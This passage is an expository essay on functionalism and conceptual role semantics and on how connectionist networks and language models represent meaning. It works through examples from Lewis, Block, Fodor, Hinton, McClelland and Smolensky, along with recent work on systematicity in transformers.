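Both definitions contain the whole theory and differ only in the last letter. Neither uses the word "pain" or "anxiety", so neither state has to be defined before the other. Simultaneous equations work in a similar way. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 determines x on its own, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3.

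Suppose physiologists discover that sitting on a tack puts people into brain state 12, that state 12 makes them say "ouch" and also causes brain state 40, and that state 40 makes them bite their nails. The pair (12, 40) fits the theory, so state 12 is pain and state 40 is anxiety. The reverse order does not fit, because state 40 does not cause state 12.

Another pair also fits the definitions above. The tack causes a signal in a nerve on its way to the brain, and this signal indirectly causes the "ouch" and state 40, so it would be a pain too. Lewis required that only one set of states fit the theory. If several did, he thought, "pain" would be like "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two. We can rule out the nerve signal by adding to the theory that a blow to the head also causes pain, because such a blow does not cause the signal. Lewis wanted to include every truism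 about the causes and effects of mental states that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. A few could be false, just as the detective could be wrong about the time of the bomb by twenty minutes and still identify the murderers.

Adding more detail would not help with the duplicated hidden unit in the staircase network. Two units detect that both switches are up, so on Lewis's method a name for "the" unit that does this would refer to nothing.

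Functionalists also disagree about what these definitions pick out. For Lewis, pain is whatever state occupies the role, which in humans is a brain state and in a robot might be a state of its circuits. Block compares this to a winning lottery number, which may be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. The two numbers need have nothing in common that explains why they won. For Putnam, pain is the functional state itself, so an octopus and a person can be in the same state. Pain consists of relations only on Putnam's version. On Lewis's, relations determine which state counts as pain, but what that state is may also depend on its chemistry.

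### One changed role affects every other

If the definition of every mental state contains the whole theory, a change anywhere in the theory affects them all. If some people hum when anxious instead of biting their nails, the toy theory implies that they are never anxious. It also implies that they are never in pain, because what seems to be their pain does not cause a state that causes nail-biting. Block and Jerry Fodor raised this problem with a more realistic example. Some people say "damn" when they stub a toe and others say "darn", and the difference can be psychologically significant. A theory that includes this difference gives the two groups different pains, therefore different desires to avoid pain, and so on for all their other mental states.

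Lewis is better protected than most functionalists, because he used only truisms that everyone knows and required only most of them to be true. No truism specifies which word people use when they stub a toe. A good scientific psychology might well include such details, so functionalists who want to take their definitions from it lack this protection.

Even so, Lewis accepted that mental terms "stand or fall together". Suppose it is an essential truism, with no exceptions, that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. Someone might then have the brain state that is normally the belief that one is in pain, but not the one that is normally pain. Nothing in this person would fit the theory, so on Lewis's account they would have no mental states at all. He did not commit himself to such a truism, but he accepted that this would follow from it.

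### From causal roles to meanings

A theory cannot list a role for each belief, because there may be no limit to how many different things people can believe. A list would also miss the connection between believing that John loves Mary and believing that Mary loves John. Lewis suggested treating belief as a single relation between people and propositions, the things they believe. But this does not explain what gives a person's belief its particular content.

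According to conceptual role semantics, a belief's content comes from the part the belief plays in thinking. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, traces the view to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use and to Wilfrid Sellars, and credits its revival to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field. The view fits the way students learn physics. No one can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" one by one in everyday words, so students learn the terms together by using them to solve problems.

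A thought's conceptual role is the part of its causal role that includes only causes and effects involved in reasoning, deciding and the like. Happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system, but that is presumably not part of what they mean. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares this distinction to the culinary role of herring, which excludes effects unrelated to human dining, such as the amusement herring may occasionally give penguins.

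The word "and" is the clearest case. Someone who accepts "it is cold" and "it is wet" can infer "it is cold and it is wet", and from that sentence can infer either part. If these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, the first ensures that the longer sentence is true whenever both parts are, and the others ensure that both parts are true whenever the longer sentence is. Together they determine exactly when the longer sentence is true, without any further facts about the sound of "and" or about any object in the world.

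"If" works in a similar way. On Block's causal account, a mental sentence means "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" when it interacts properly with other mental sentences. It tends to produce "Felix is an animal" when combined with "Felix is a cat", and "Felix is not a cat" when combined with "Felix is not an animal". It also tends to start a search for evidence that Felix is a cat when the thinker wonders whether Felix is an animal.

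"Dog" is much harder, because it is unclear which inferences count. If we count only those that follow from a definition, we can infer that a dog is an animal and a grown-up puppy, and that a cat is an animal and a grown-up kitten. Block (1993) points out in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* that these two sets of inferences have the same form, so they cannot distinguish dogs from cats unless "puppy" and "kitten" already differ in meaning. Including the fact that dogs bark would help, but it is not part of a definition, and once such ordinary facts are included, it is hard to justify leaving any out.

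People also make mistakes. Calling a coyote a "dog" by mistake should not make "dog" mean "dog or coyote". The same problem arose with the frog that snaps at a bee, and Saul Kripke found it even in arithmetic. Someone who answers "5" to 57 + 65 may have added wrongly, or may have correctly applied a different rule that matches addition everywhere except here. Some philosophers look to how people would correct themselves. Others doubt that this would settle the matter, since a person who added wrongly and a person following the other rule might correct themselves in the same way. Philosophers may be able to define an ideal role that leaves out errors, as the law of free fall leaves out friction, but they would then have to explain how to choose the ideal.

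### Roles that stop at the skin

Another of Putnam's arguments seems to show that meaning can't consist entirely of a role inside the head. He imagined a Twin Earth exactly like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth make all the same inferences, but only the person on Earth is thinking about water.

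Block's answer, which Field and others also favoured, is that meaning has two factors. The internal factor, or narrow meaning, is the conceptual role, which stops at the surface of the body. The external factor connects words to things, perhaps through a chain of causes. The doubles share the first factor but not the second. If their trousers catch fire, both think "water puts out fires" and jump into the nearest pool. Block thought that psychologists need narrow meaning to explain why the doubles do the same thing. Conversely, two thoughts about the same person can have different effects. If Block thinks "I am about to be run over", he jumps aside. If he thinks "Ned Block is about to be run over", he may stay where he is, because he may have forgotten who he is and believe he is Napoleon.

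Block also imagined a bus in which half the tourists come from Earth and half from Twin Earth. Psychologists who classified beliefs only by what they refer to would find a large difference between the two groups' attitudes to water, but it would correspond to no difference in their genes, their brains or anything that had ever reached their senses. The example makes a good case that psychology needs something like narrow meaning, but it does not establish that narrow meaning is a kind of meaning. Block was content to call it a determinant of meaning.

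Block assigns internal and external relations to separate factors, but Harman preferred a single factor, with roles that extend into the world and include the things people see and handle.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds Block's two factors together. If the factors are separate, why couldn't a sentence have the conceptual role of "water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number? Block replied that everyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions has to answer this. That is fair, but he could have answered more helpfully by appealing to his view that narrow meaning determines what a word would refer to in each possible setting, as "water" refers to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If he is right, the role limits what the sentence can be about, although he did not specify how.

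### Do meanings combine in a way that roles do not?

*Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (Fodor and Lepore, 1991) raised an objection that does not depend on the outside world. Language is compositional: the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Fodor and Lepore considered this non-negotiable because it explains how people can understand endless new sentences, and why a language that can express "John loves Mary" can also express "Mary loves John".

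Suppose you believe that brown cows are dangerous. You will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. This inference is part of the phrase's role, but it seems to come from your beliefs about the world rather than from the roles of the words. If meanings are compositional and roles are not, then meanings cannot be roles.

Degrees of belief do not obviously help. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and ten of the cows are brown. If nine of those ten are dangerous and nothing else is, the chance that a cow is dangerous is 0.9%, and so is the chance that a brown thing is, but the chance that a brown cow is dangerous is 90%. The first two probabilities alone do not determine the third.

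The obvious solution is to count only analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal". These do follow from the roles of the words. But many philosophers, persuaded by W. V. Quine, deny that there is any principled line between truths of meaning and truths about the world. Fodor and Lepore concluded that one cannot accept conceptual role semantics, compositionality and Quine's view together.

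Block answered in 1993 that the roles of words can include more than Fodor and Lepore assumed. The role of "cow" can include the inference to "dangerous if brown", so the role of "brown cow" follows from the roles of its words. (Block's own example was a rattling snake.) The same reply works for the probabilities, because a full account of what you believe about cows includes the 90% chance that a cow is dangerous if it is brown. Block suggested more generally that we can identify the meaning of a sentence with the inferences to and from it, and the meaning of a word with the meanings of all the sentences that contain it. We can then always recover the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts.

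On Block's proposal, however, a sentence's meaning can be recovered from the meanings of its words only because those meanings already include it. Nobody could come to understand a new sentence by looking it up in a word meaning that contains every sentence. Block conceded that his proposal does not explain how people represent meanings or understand new combinations, and thought a separate psychological theory should explain this. So he refuted the formal argument but did not explain the ability to understand new sentences, which had made compositionality seem non-negotiable. He was right, though, that the underlying problem is holism, and that the compositionality objection adds less to it than Fodor and Lepore believed.

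McCullagh questions another assumption, that compositionality must be "atomistic", with the meanings of phrases built up from single words alone. If the starting points could also include some facts about phrases, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" could be one of them. Other defenders include only some inferences. Paul Horwich, for instance, would include only the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use, whether or not they are analytic. This would solve the problem if someone could identify those regularities for a word like "dog". Block admits that supporters have not agreed on how to choose which inferences to include, and he describes conceptual role semantics as more of a framework than a theory. He also suggested replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, so that deciding whether two minds share a concept would require measurement.

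### Roles for units instead of beliefs

Lewis and Block both attached roles to mental states that ordinary language already names, such as pain or the belief that Felix is a cat. In a neural network, units have the causal roles, and most units correspond to nothing we have a word for. In the late 1980s Andy Clark argued that connectionism therefore suggests a "microfunctionalism", in which the mind still depends on causal roles, but the roles belong to very small elements and do not correspond neatly to beliefs and desires.

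Some philosophers concluded from connectionism that beliefs and desires do not exist, a position called eliminativism. Lewis's method shows why this was tempting, since if "belief" names whatever occupies a certain role, and a brain contains only units with quite different roles, the word may name nothing. Clark replied in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good high-level description can group physically different mechanisms without picking out any discrete inner state. On this view, people who believe it will rain may have little in common at the level of units, but the description still captures something true about them. Lewis could also reply that he never required the occupant of a role to be small or localised, so a pattern spread over millions of units might qualify.

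Theiss and colleagues found that networks can solve the staircase problem with different internal arrangements. A functionalist who considers only the switches and the lamp will treat these networks as the same, while a microfunctionalist will treat them as different. No two brains have identical connections, so if every unit's role helped define a thought, no two people would have the same one. Microfunctionalism therefore makes the problem of "damn" and "darn" worse, unless it includes a rule for which small differences to ignore.

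### Does a language model have conceptual roles?

Language models learn from text, so their words have no direct connection to things. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such models therefore cannot learn meanings. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. It could not pick out a coconut, even if it learned to talk about coconuts well.

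In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) objected that this assumes reference is the key to meaning. We all understand "postage stamp", but a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, among intelligent ants, consist of a scent. No one has considered all of these cases in advance. Something is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. If people invent a new way to pay, such as the credit card, we immediately know that it can buy stamps. On this account, the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like, but has learned other parts. Piantadosi and Hill treated reference as one optional aspect of a role, important for some concepts and not for others.

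If Piantadosi and Hill are right, we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its design, its training data or the fact that it learned by predicting words. For example, an internal state means "and" only if it combines with the states for "true" and "false" in the right way. They compared learning from text to inferring gravity from the movements of the moon. Gravity produced those movements, and human thought produced the text, so in both cases the evidence may reveal what produced it. They also pointed to AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never encountered a zinc ion, but it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

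Their conclusion about where to look seems right for anyone who accepts conceptual role semantics. Their evidence that models already have such roles was weaker. Much of it was either success at tasks, which is only indirect evidence about internal states, or similarity between the vectors (lists of numbers) that models use to represent words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, doubted that such similarity is enough. Conceptual roles traditionally involve inference and the combination of concepts, as in a small theory of the subject, and two vectors can be similar without either.

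If something is a dog, we can infer that it is an animal, but the reverse inference fails. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors depends on the angle between them, which is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot record the direction of the inference. This counts against similarity as a complete account of conceptual roles. Language models may still have such roles, because a model also transforms its vectors as it processes a sentence, and these transformations can easily work in one direction only. To find out whether "dog" has the right role in a model, researchers would have to change the model's internal state for "dog" and see whether its conclusions about animals change too.

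Some philosophers have turned to Robert Brandom's inferentialism, a version of the view that makes meaning depend on the norms governing inference in a community. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Havlík argues that language models have semantics and do not merely manipulate symbols. He also reports Anders Søgaard's view that they can have inferential meaning and, under certain conditions, referential meaning. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) develops the comparison with Brandom in more detail. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models process language without first representing the world, and that models become subject to norms when people rank their answers and further training favours the preferred ones. They acknowledge that Brandom's theory, which concerns statements and reasons, fits awkwardly with a system that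 computes with vectors.

The norms are the least convincing part. Raters may prefer an answer because it is polite or well written, so their approval doesn't necessarily mean they judged an inference to be correct. We also normally expect speakers to stand by what follows from their claims. Millière and Buckner observed in 2024 that a model asked to respond as a bird scientist would tend to give accurate facts about birds, but might deny that birds exist if asked to respond as a conspiracy theorist. People can play parts too, but once they stop, we can usually tell which inferences they accept. It is less clear which of a model's inferences make up the role of "bird" when its claims change with each request.

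Fodor and Lepore (2001) also used the problem of brown cows against Brandom's theory in *Brandom's Burdens*. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that language models weaken this objection by calling strict compositionality into question. A model adjusts its vector for "cow" according to the surrounding words, so it does not have to build "brown cow" from two fixed meanings. But models can also handle sentences that no one has written before, and the context-dependence of their vectors does not explain how. They may combine reusable parts, in which case Fodor and Lepore were right about what understanding requires, even if they were wrong that roles could not provide it.

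## How connection weights hold what a network knows

According to Clark's microfunctionalism, the roles that make up a mind belong to units too small to have names in ordinary language. This doesn't explain how a brain could acquire units with useful roles. One answer comes from the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), in which the psychologists David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues argued that a person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections among simple units, and that learning consists of adjusting those strengths.

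Most psychologists at the time modelled the mind on a computer program. If someone took 750 milliseconds to recognise a word and press a button, they tried to divide that time into separate stages, such as encoding the word, comparing it with memory, deciding and responding. In *The Emergent Mind*, a podcast interview from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, McClelland recalled that Rumelhart worked on such models for several years in the 1970s and then gave up on them. How we interpret any part of what we see or hear seems to depend on all the other parts at once. At a baseball game, for example, we take "bat" to mean the club rather than the animal.

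Rumelhart and McClelland's model of reading shows how connections can help identify an ambiguous letter. It has units for letter strokes, letters and whole words. Suppose a blot hides part of the last letter of a word that begins WOR, so that the letter could be K or R. The units for K and R both become active. But WORK is the only word that fits, so its unit becomes active and sends activation back to K, which then suppresses R. The model can also identify letters in strings that are not words. If the second letter of YEAD could be E or F, the unit for E becomes more active, because YEAR, HEAD, BEAD and several other words each match part of the string. The model behaves as if it followed rules of English spelling, although it contains only connections between particular letters and particular words.

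### Two memories in four weights

A network with two input units and two output units is enough to show how connections can store memories. The input (1, 1) stands for the sight of a rose, and (1, −1) for the sight of a steak. The network should respond with the smell of each, which is (3, 1) for the rose and (1, 3) for the steak. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs.

To find the weights, take one pair at a time and multiply each output number by each input number. Then add the products for the two pairs and halve the result. (The halving is necessary because the squares of the numbers in each input pattern add up to 2.)

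| Connection | Rose's share | Steak's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second input to first output | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| First input to second output | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second input to second output | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The weights form a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (2, −1), one row for each output unit. When the network receives the rose's pattern, the first output is 2 + 1 = 3 and the second is 2 − 1 = 1. For the steak, the outputs are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3.

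Both memories depend on every weight. The weight from the first input to the first output is 2, and no one can tell from that number that 1.5 of it came from the rose. Setting it to zero spoils both memories, because the rose then produces (1, 1) and the steak (−1, 3). In a filing cabinet, someone can remove one document and leave the rest intact. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, concluded that patterns which are not currently active "do not exist anywhere"; the weights only make it possible to recreate them.

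If the network creates a pattern each time, remembering is a kind of reconstruction. A slightly faded rose, (1, 0.8), produces (2.8, 1.2), which is close to the right smell. The input (1, 0), halfway between the two sights, produces (2, 2), halfway between the two smells, although the network never learned that smell. Hinton and colleagues therefore thought there was no sharp distinction between a genuine memory and a plausible invention, either in the network or in people.

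The recipe for the weights is a version of Hebb's idea that connections grow stronger between cells that are active together. It works here because multiplying the two input patterns number by number and adding the products gives zero. If the steak's input pattern had been (1, 0), the recipe's weights would have produced (3.5, 2.5) for the rose instead of (3, 1). Weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, −2) would still give the correct outputs for both, but finding them takes a learning rule that corrects errors.

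Different experiences can also lead to the same weights. A network that learned to answer (1, 0) with (2, 2) and (0, 1) with (1, −1) would have the same matrix, so no one could tell from the weights alone which pairs had produced them. The weights do determine how the network would respond to every possible input. The claim that knowledge lies in the connections is most plausible if "knowledge" means this set of dispositions. It is less plausible if "knowledge" means a record of the past, or if the claim is supposed to explain why the patterns are about roses, which presumably depends on the network's links to eyes and noses.

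### A unit that stands for Lance

In 1981 McClelland built a network that stored facts about the 27 members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It stored each man's name, gang, age bracket, education, marital status and occupation (burglar, bookie or pusher). Each of these properties had its own unit, and so did each man. Excitatory connections ran both ways between a man's unit and the units for his properties. Units for alternatives, such as "single" and "married", inhibited each other.

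Activating the unit for the name "Lance" activates the unit for Lance himself, which activates the units for his properties. The network can also retrieve a name from properties. Activating "Shark" and "in his 20s" activates the unit for Ken, the only man who fits both, and then the units for his name and other properties. If one of the clues is wrong, the network usually still settles on the man who fits best.

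The network can also fill in missing facts. When McClelland removed the information that Lance was a burglar, the units for other men very similar to Lance became partly active, and because those men were all burglars, the network filled in "burglar" for Lance. Activating only the unit for "Jet" produced the profile of a typical Jet: single, in his 20s and with a junior high school education. Nine of the fifteen Jets had each of these properties, but no Jet had all three. McClelland had not stored this generalisation anywhere. It came from many weak influences, while the men's names nearly cancelled each other out.

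The unit for Lance contains no copy of the facts about him. It is the same kind of unit as the one for Ken, and if someone swapped all their connections, each would represent the other man. Downes (2009), in *TNP 5. Distributed Representation*, likewise says that a unit in this network represents a person through its connections and not through any characteristic of its own. Only the units in the middle are a clear case of the relational view, however. The unit for "burglar" means burglar because McClelland labelled it that way, and the network's users rely on his labels.

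### Features that nobody supplied

McClelland chose the connections by hand. It was harder for connectionists to show that a network could develop useful internal states of its own, and backpropagation let hidden units do this. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained one network to detect whether a row of six 0s and 1s was symmetrical. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, it had learned a neat solution with only two hidden units.

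In that solution, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign. The inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancelled out, leaving both hidden units off and allowing the output unit to come on. The weights on each side of the middle were also in the ratio 1:2:4. If they had all been the same size, a 1 in the first position could have cancelled a 1 in the fifth, which is not its mirror image. The network detects symmetry because of how the weights compare with one another, not because of any single weight.

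Geoffrey Hinton's best-known example used two families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and a family tree of the same shape. The network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to output everyone who fitted, in this case Colin's two aunts. It had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships. Each group fed its own six hidden units. Both sets of hidden units fed a layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 output units. Because each person had a separate input unit, the input did not make Colin any more similar to his sister than to an Italian grandfather.

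Hinton trained the network for 1,500 passes on 100 of the 104 facts of this kind and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another, which started from different random weights. A network that relied on direct correlations would have done badly, because the people in the test questions had never appeared with the right answers during training.

The six hidden units for people explain how the network managed this. One mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another recorded which generation a person belonged to, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and another recorded the branch of the family. Neither generation nor branch was explicit in the input. The network could use them for what Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, if a person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer must be someone old. Most of the units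 did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their counterpart in the Italian family tree, and the network could apply what it had learned about one family to the other. In all the test questions, it also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the wrong family.

None of the six units that represented the first person recorded that person's sex. A word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, no matter whose aunt she is. Hinton did find a unit for the sex of the answer among the six that represented relationships. He thought a gender-neutral term such as "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to record the first person's sex too. So the network's features depended on which relationships it had to learn.

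Four test questions are very few, even with two runs. "Generation" is Hinton's label for what the unit did, and he suggested avoiding the question of whether the network understood "old" by listing the people for whom a unit was active. He did not think the brain learns by backpropagation, because the procedure sends error signals backwards through the connections. But the experiment showed that a simple procedure could find features its designer had not supplied. Hayek's account of the brain had not explained how this could happen.

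### One unit or many

Hinton and colleagues call a representation local if one unit stands for one thing, and distributed if a pattern over many units stands for each thing and each unit helps to represent many things. By this definition, the Jets and Sharks network represents people locally, although Downes calls it distributed because so many connections are involved. The family-tree network represents people locally at its input and output, and in a distributed way in between.

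The distinction is not always sharp. When Lance's unit comes on, it activates a whole pattern across the units for his properties, and Hinton and colleagues thought the difference almost disappeared in this model. The main remaining difference was that Lance had a single unit that served as a "handle", which made it easy to attach a name to him.

Both kinds of representation are relational, but in different senses. A local unit has no internal structure, so only its connections can determine which man it represents. Hinton regarded this as the natural way to implement the theory that concepts get their identity from their relationships to other concepts, not from an internal essence. A distributed pattern has internal structure. Colin's pattern over the six hidden units resembles some people's patterns more than others, and would even if no connection joined them. The Stanford Encyclopedia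 of Philosophy observes that the internal properties of such a pattern carry information about what it represents.

A defender of the relational view can answer that Colin's pattern has this structure because of family relations. The network developed a unit for generation because generation helps to predict who is whose aunt. A high activation in that unit also works as a sign of generation only if the weights of later layers use it as one. The answer is reasonable, but it relies partly on how the pattern arose and partly on how the network uses it, and only the use is a relation among the network's present states.

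The internal structure of representations affects learning. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network that represents both animals with overlapping patterns generalizes this way automatically, because learning the fact about chimpanzees changes the weights from the units the two patterns share. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights from the shared units to "likes onions" fall again, and liking onions becomes associated with whatever distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes. With local units, one for each animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not affect the gorilla unit, so the designer needs another mechanism for generalization.

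### Whoever can think one thought can think the other

Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of 460 English verbs. Like young children, it went through a period of adding the regular ending to irregular verbs, as in "broked". They took this as evidence that a network can behave as if it had learned a rule without storing one. But Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out in 1988 that the network did badly on some regular verbs it had not been trained on, which they thought revealed a basic weakness in connectionist models.

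In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Similarly, anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". They called this feature of thought systematicity. On the classical theory they favoured, the mind works like a digital computer that processes sentences in a "language of thought". The thought that John loves Mary literally contains symbols for John, loving and Mary, so a thinker who has it can form the other thought by rearranging the same symbols.

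A network that only turns on units for John, loving and Mary represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" in the same way. One remedy is to use separate units for John as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved, which is roughly how Hinton's family-tree network treats people. But a network could then learn to use one set of units and not the other. Hinton saw that if the John who hits Mary and the John whom Mary divorces have different representations, it is unclear how the system would identify them as the same man. He thought a network would need a way to translate both into a common representation, which the family-tree network lacked.

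Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionist networks either fail to account for systematicity or account for it by implementing a classical system of symbols, in which case the network is only the hardware. Connectionists disagreed about how bad the second option would be. Hinton and colleagues had already written that distributed representations were a way of implementing more abstract schemes, not an alternative to them, but they expected the implementation to bring new abilities, such as automatic generalisation.

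Fodor and Brian McLaughlin later granted that people can train networks to be systematic, but replied that people can also train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so connectionism does not explain why nearly all human thought is systematic. Several philosophers answered that this applies equally to classical systems, because a programmer can write symbolic rules that accept one sentence and reject the other. That seems right. To explain systematicity, both sides need a further assumption about how the system works, because neither networks nor symbols guarantee it.

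### A thought as a sum of products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how a network could combine reusable parts without giving each part its own place. His method multiplies the pattern for each thing by the pattern for its role, then adds up the results. To illustrate with the numbers from the rose and the steak, let John be (3, 1) and Mary (1, 3), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1).

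Multiplying each of John's numbers by each number for "lover" gives 3, 3, 1, 1. Multiplying each of Mary's numbers by each number for "beloved" gives 1, −1, 3, −3. The thought that John loves Mary is the sum, (4, 2, 4, −2), which is a pattern of activation over four units. If Mary is the lover and John the beloved, the sum is (4, −2, 4, 2), so the same people and roles produce a different pattern.

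We can find the lover in the first pattern by splitting it into the pairs (4, 2) and (4, −2), multiplying each pair by the pattern for "lover", (1, 1), then adding up each pair's products and halving each sum. This gives (3, 1), the pattern for John. The same steps with (1, −1) give (1, 3), the pattern for Mary. The arithmetic is the same as in the network that stored two smells, but here the products form activations instead of weights.

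No group of units in this pattern stands for John alone. Yet a network can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" without first extracting John or Mary, just by reversing the signs of the second and fourth activations. The same two reversals would work for any other couple. The usual test for a language of thought is that producing a complex representation must also produce its parts, as writing "John loves Mary" also writes "John". Smolensky's patterns fail this test, although they carry the information about the parts and a network can use it.

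This is a good answer to the charge that networks must either ignore the structure of a thought or contain separate symbols. It is not a complete one, because roles and the things that fill them look very much like a programmer's variables and values, and a critic can say that Smolensky has found an ingenious way to implement them. Networks also need not adopt this scheme, and it requires many units. The number of features is multiplied by the number of role features, so a hundred features for people and ten for roles require 1,000 units. Putting one thought inside another multiplies the number again.

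The example matters for the relational view because systematicity requires John to be the same in both thoughts, which would be impossible if every new combination changed him completely. In Smolensky's scheme, John's pattern is (3, 1) in both, but it can be recovered only through its relation to a role.

### What language models changed

In 1994 Robert Hadley proposed calling a network strongly systematic only if it could handle "Mary loves John" without having been trained on any sentence with "Mary" as its subject. In 2018 Loula, Baroni and Lake trained networks on commands such as "jump around left". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which was not in their training data, but did very badly when commands were longer or shorter than the training commands. According to the encyclopedia, no one had yet built a network that could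 process complex meanings across a full range of new inputs.

That judgement predates large language models, which can interpret and write new, complicated sentences. Their success makes it hard to maintain that neural networks cannot do what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. However, researchers still have trouble finding out how the models do it, because they are trained on so much text that it may contain nearly every construction. To avoid this problem, researchers train smaller models on artificial languages and deliberately leave out certain combinations.

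Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are almost perfect at using a known word in a familiar structure, even if that word never appeared in that structure during training. On some tests, transformers failed almost completely at building new structures, such as longer chains of phrases like "the cup on the table in the room". But researchers later traced part of this failure to accidental patterns in how the tests encoded meanings. When they removed those patterns, the same kind of network did much better.

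In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, so that it had to learn to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It became as accurate as people on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than it had seen in training. How serious these failures are depends partly on whether the network is supposed to match an ideal symbol processor, which would not make such errors, or the people in the experiment, who were not perfectly systematic either.

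Millière and Buckner describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models track which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a "binding ID" vector. In a text about Ann in Paris and Bo in Rome, a model would mark Ann and Paris with one vector and Bo and Rome with another. This does the same job as Smolensky's products by simpler means, and no one designed the models to do it.

These findings suggest an answer to the complaint that systematicity in a network is only an accident. A network that had to learn every sentence separately would predict text badly. A reusable way of binding things to roles makes prediction easier, just as a unit for generation made it easier for a network to name someone's aunt. On this account, models become systematic because they learn from text by systematic speakers. That may explain why language models are systematic, but it doesn't explain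 why human thought is, an objection Fodor would have pressed.

Millière and Buckner leave open whether such mechanisms amount to a classical language of thought. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that human brains do not have one. Defenders of the classical theory often treat neuroscience as relevant only to how the brain implements its symbols. Piccinini replies that every way of processing symbols needs suitable machinery, and that neurons do not process strings of digits as a computer does. He thinks some neural representations nevertheless mirror part of the structure of natural language.

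If Piccinini is right, a system can have sentence-like representations without being a digital symbol processor, a possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma leaves out. He does not provide a detailed model of such a system, so it is hard to say how well one would explain systematicity. His conclusion is also about brains, so it leaves open whether a language model, which has weighted connections like a brain but shares little of its biology, could implement classical symbols.

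### Do the mechanisms matter?

McClelland returned to these ideas with the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri in *The Emergent Mind* (2025). They call interactions between neurons "the engine of the mind" (quoted in Science and Culture Today, 2026). On their account, seeing a face or worrying about missing a train is a pattern of activation over many neurons, and what we know lies in the strengths of the connections between them. They regard people and language models as two versions of the same phenomenon. But they admit that how neural processes produce conscious experience "remains elusive", so the book does not establish the strongest relational claim.

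In the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute interview, McClelland extended the view to knowledge that people can put into words. Readers may easily accept that no one tells poodles from other dogs by following a list of rules. McClelland thinks that the ability to say that poodles have curly hair also lies in connections, which formed as we learned to anticipate what other people say. He also said that "no one neuron ever really makes a difference". This claim fits distributed representations much better than his own Jets and Sharks network, in which a single unit stood for Lance, though he never meant those units to correspond to single neurons.

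According to Science and Culture Today, Suri and McClelland are mostly functionalists, but they insist that "the mechanisms do matter" as well as the abstract program. In the interview, McClelland gives an example that suggests why. If you hear how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich in a language you know, the whole thought "hangs before the mind", and you could repeat the sentence almost exactly. In a language you don't know, you hear sounds but retain little of them. McClelland believes that the parts of a thought hold together because they support one another, as activation runs in both directions between sounds, words and meanings. He cites patients with brain damage who have lost access to the meanings of words and also have trouble retaining the words themselves.

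McClelland thinks today's AI systems mostly lack this two-way flow, because activation passes through their layers in one direction. This slightly overstates the difference for language models, which feed each word they produce back in as input and so can influence their own later processing. Still, a system without two-way connections might give the same answers as a person while its thoughts held together differently, or not at all.

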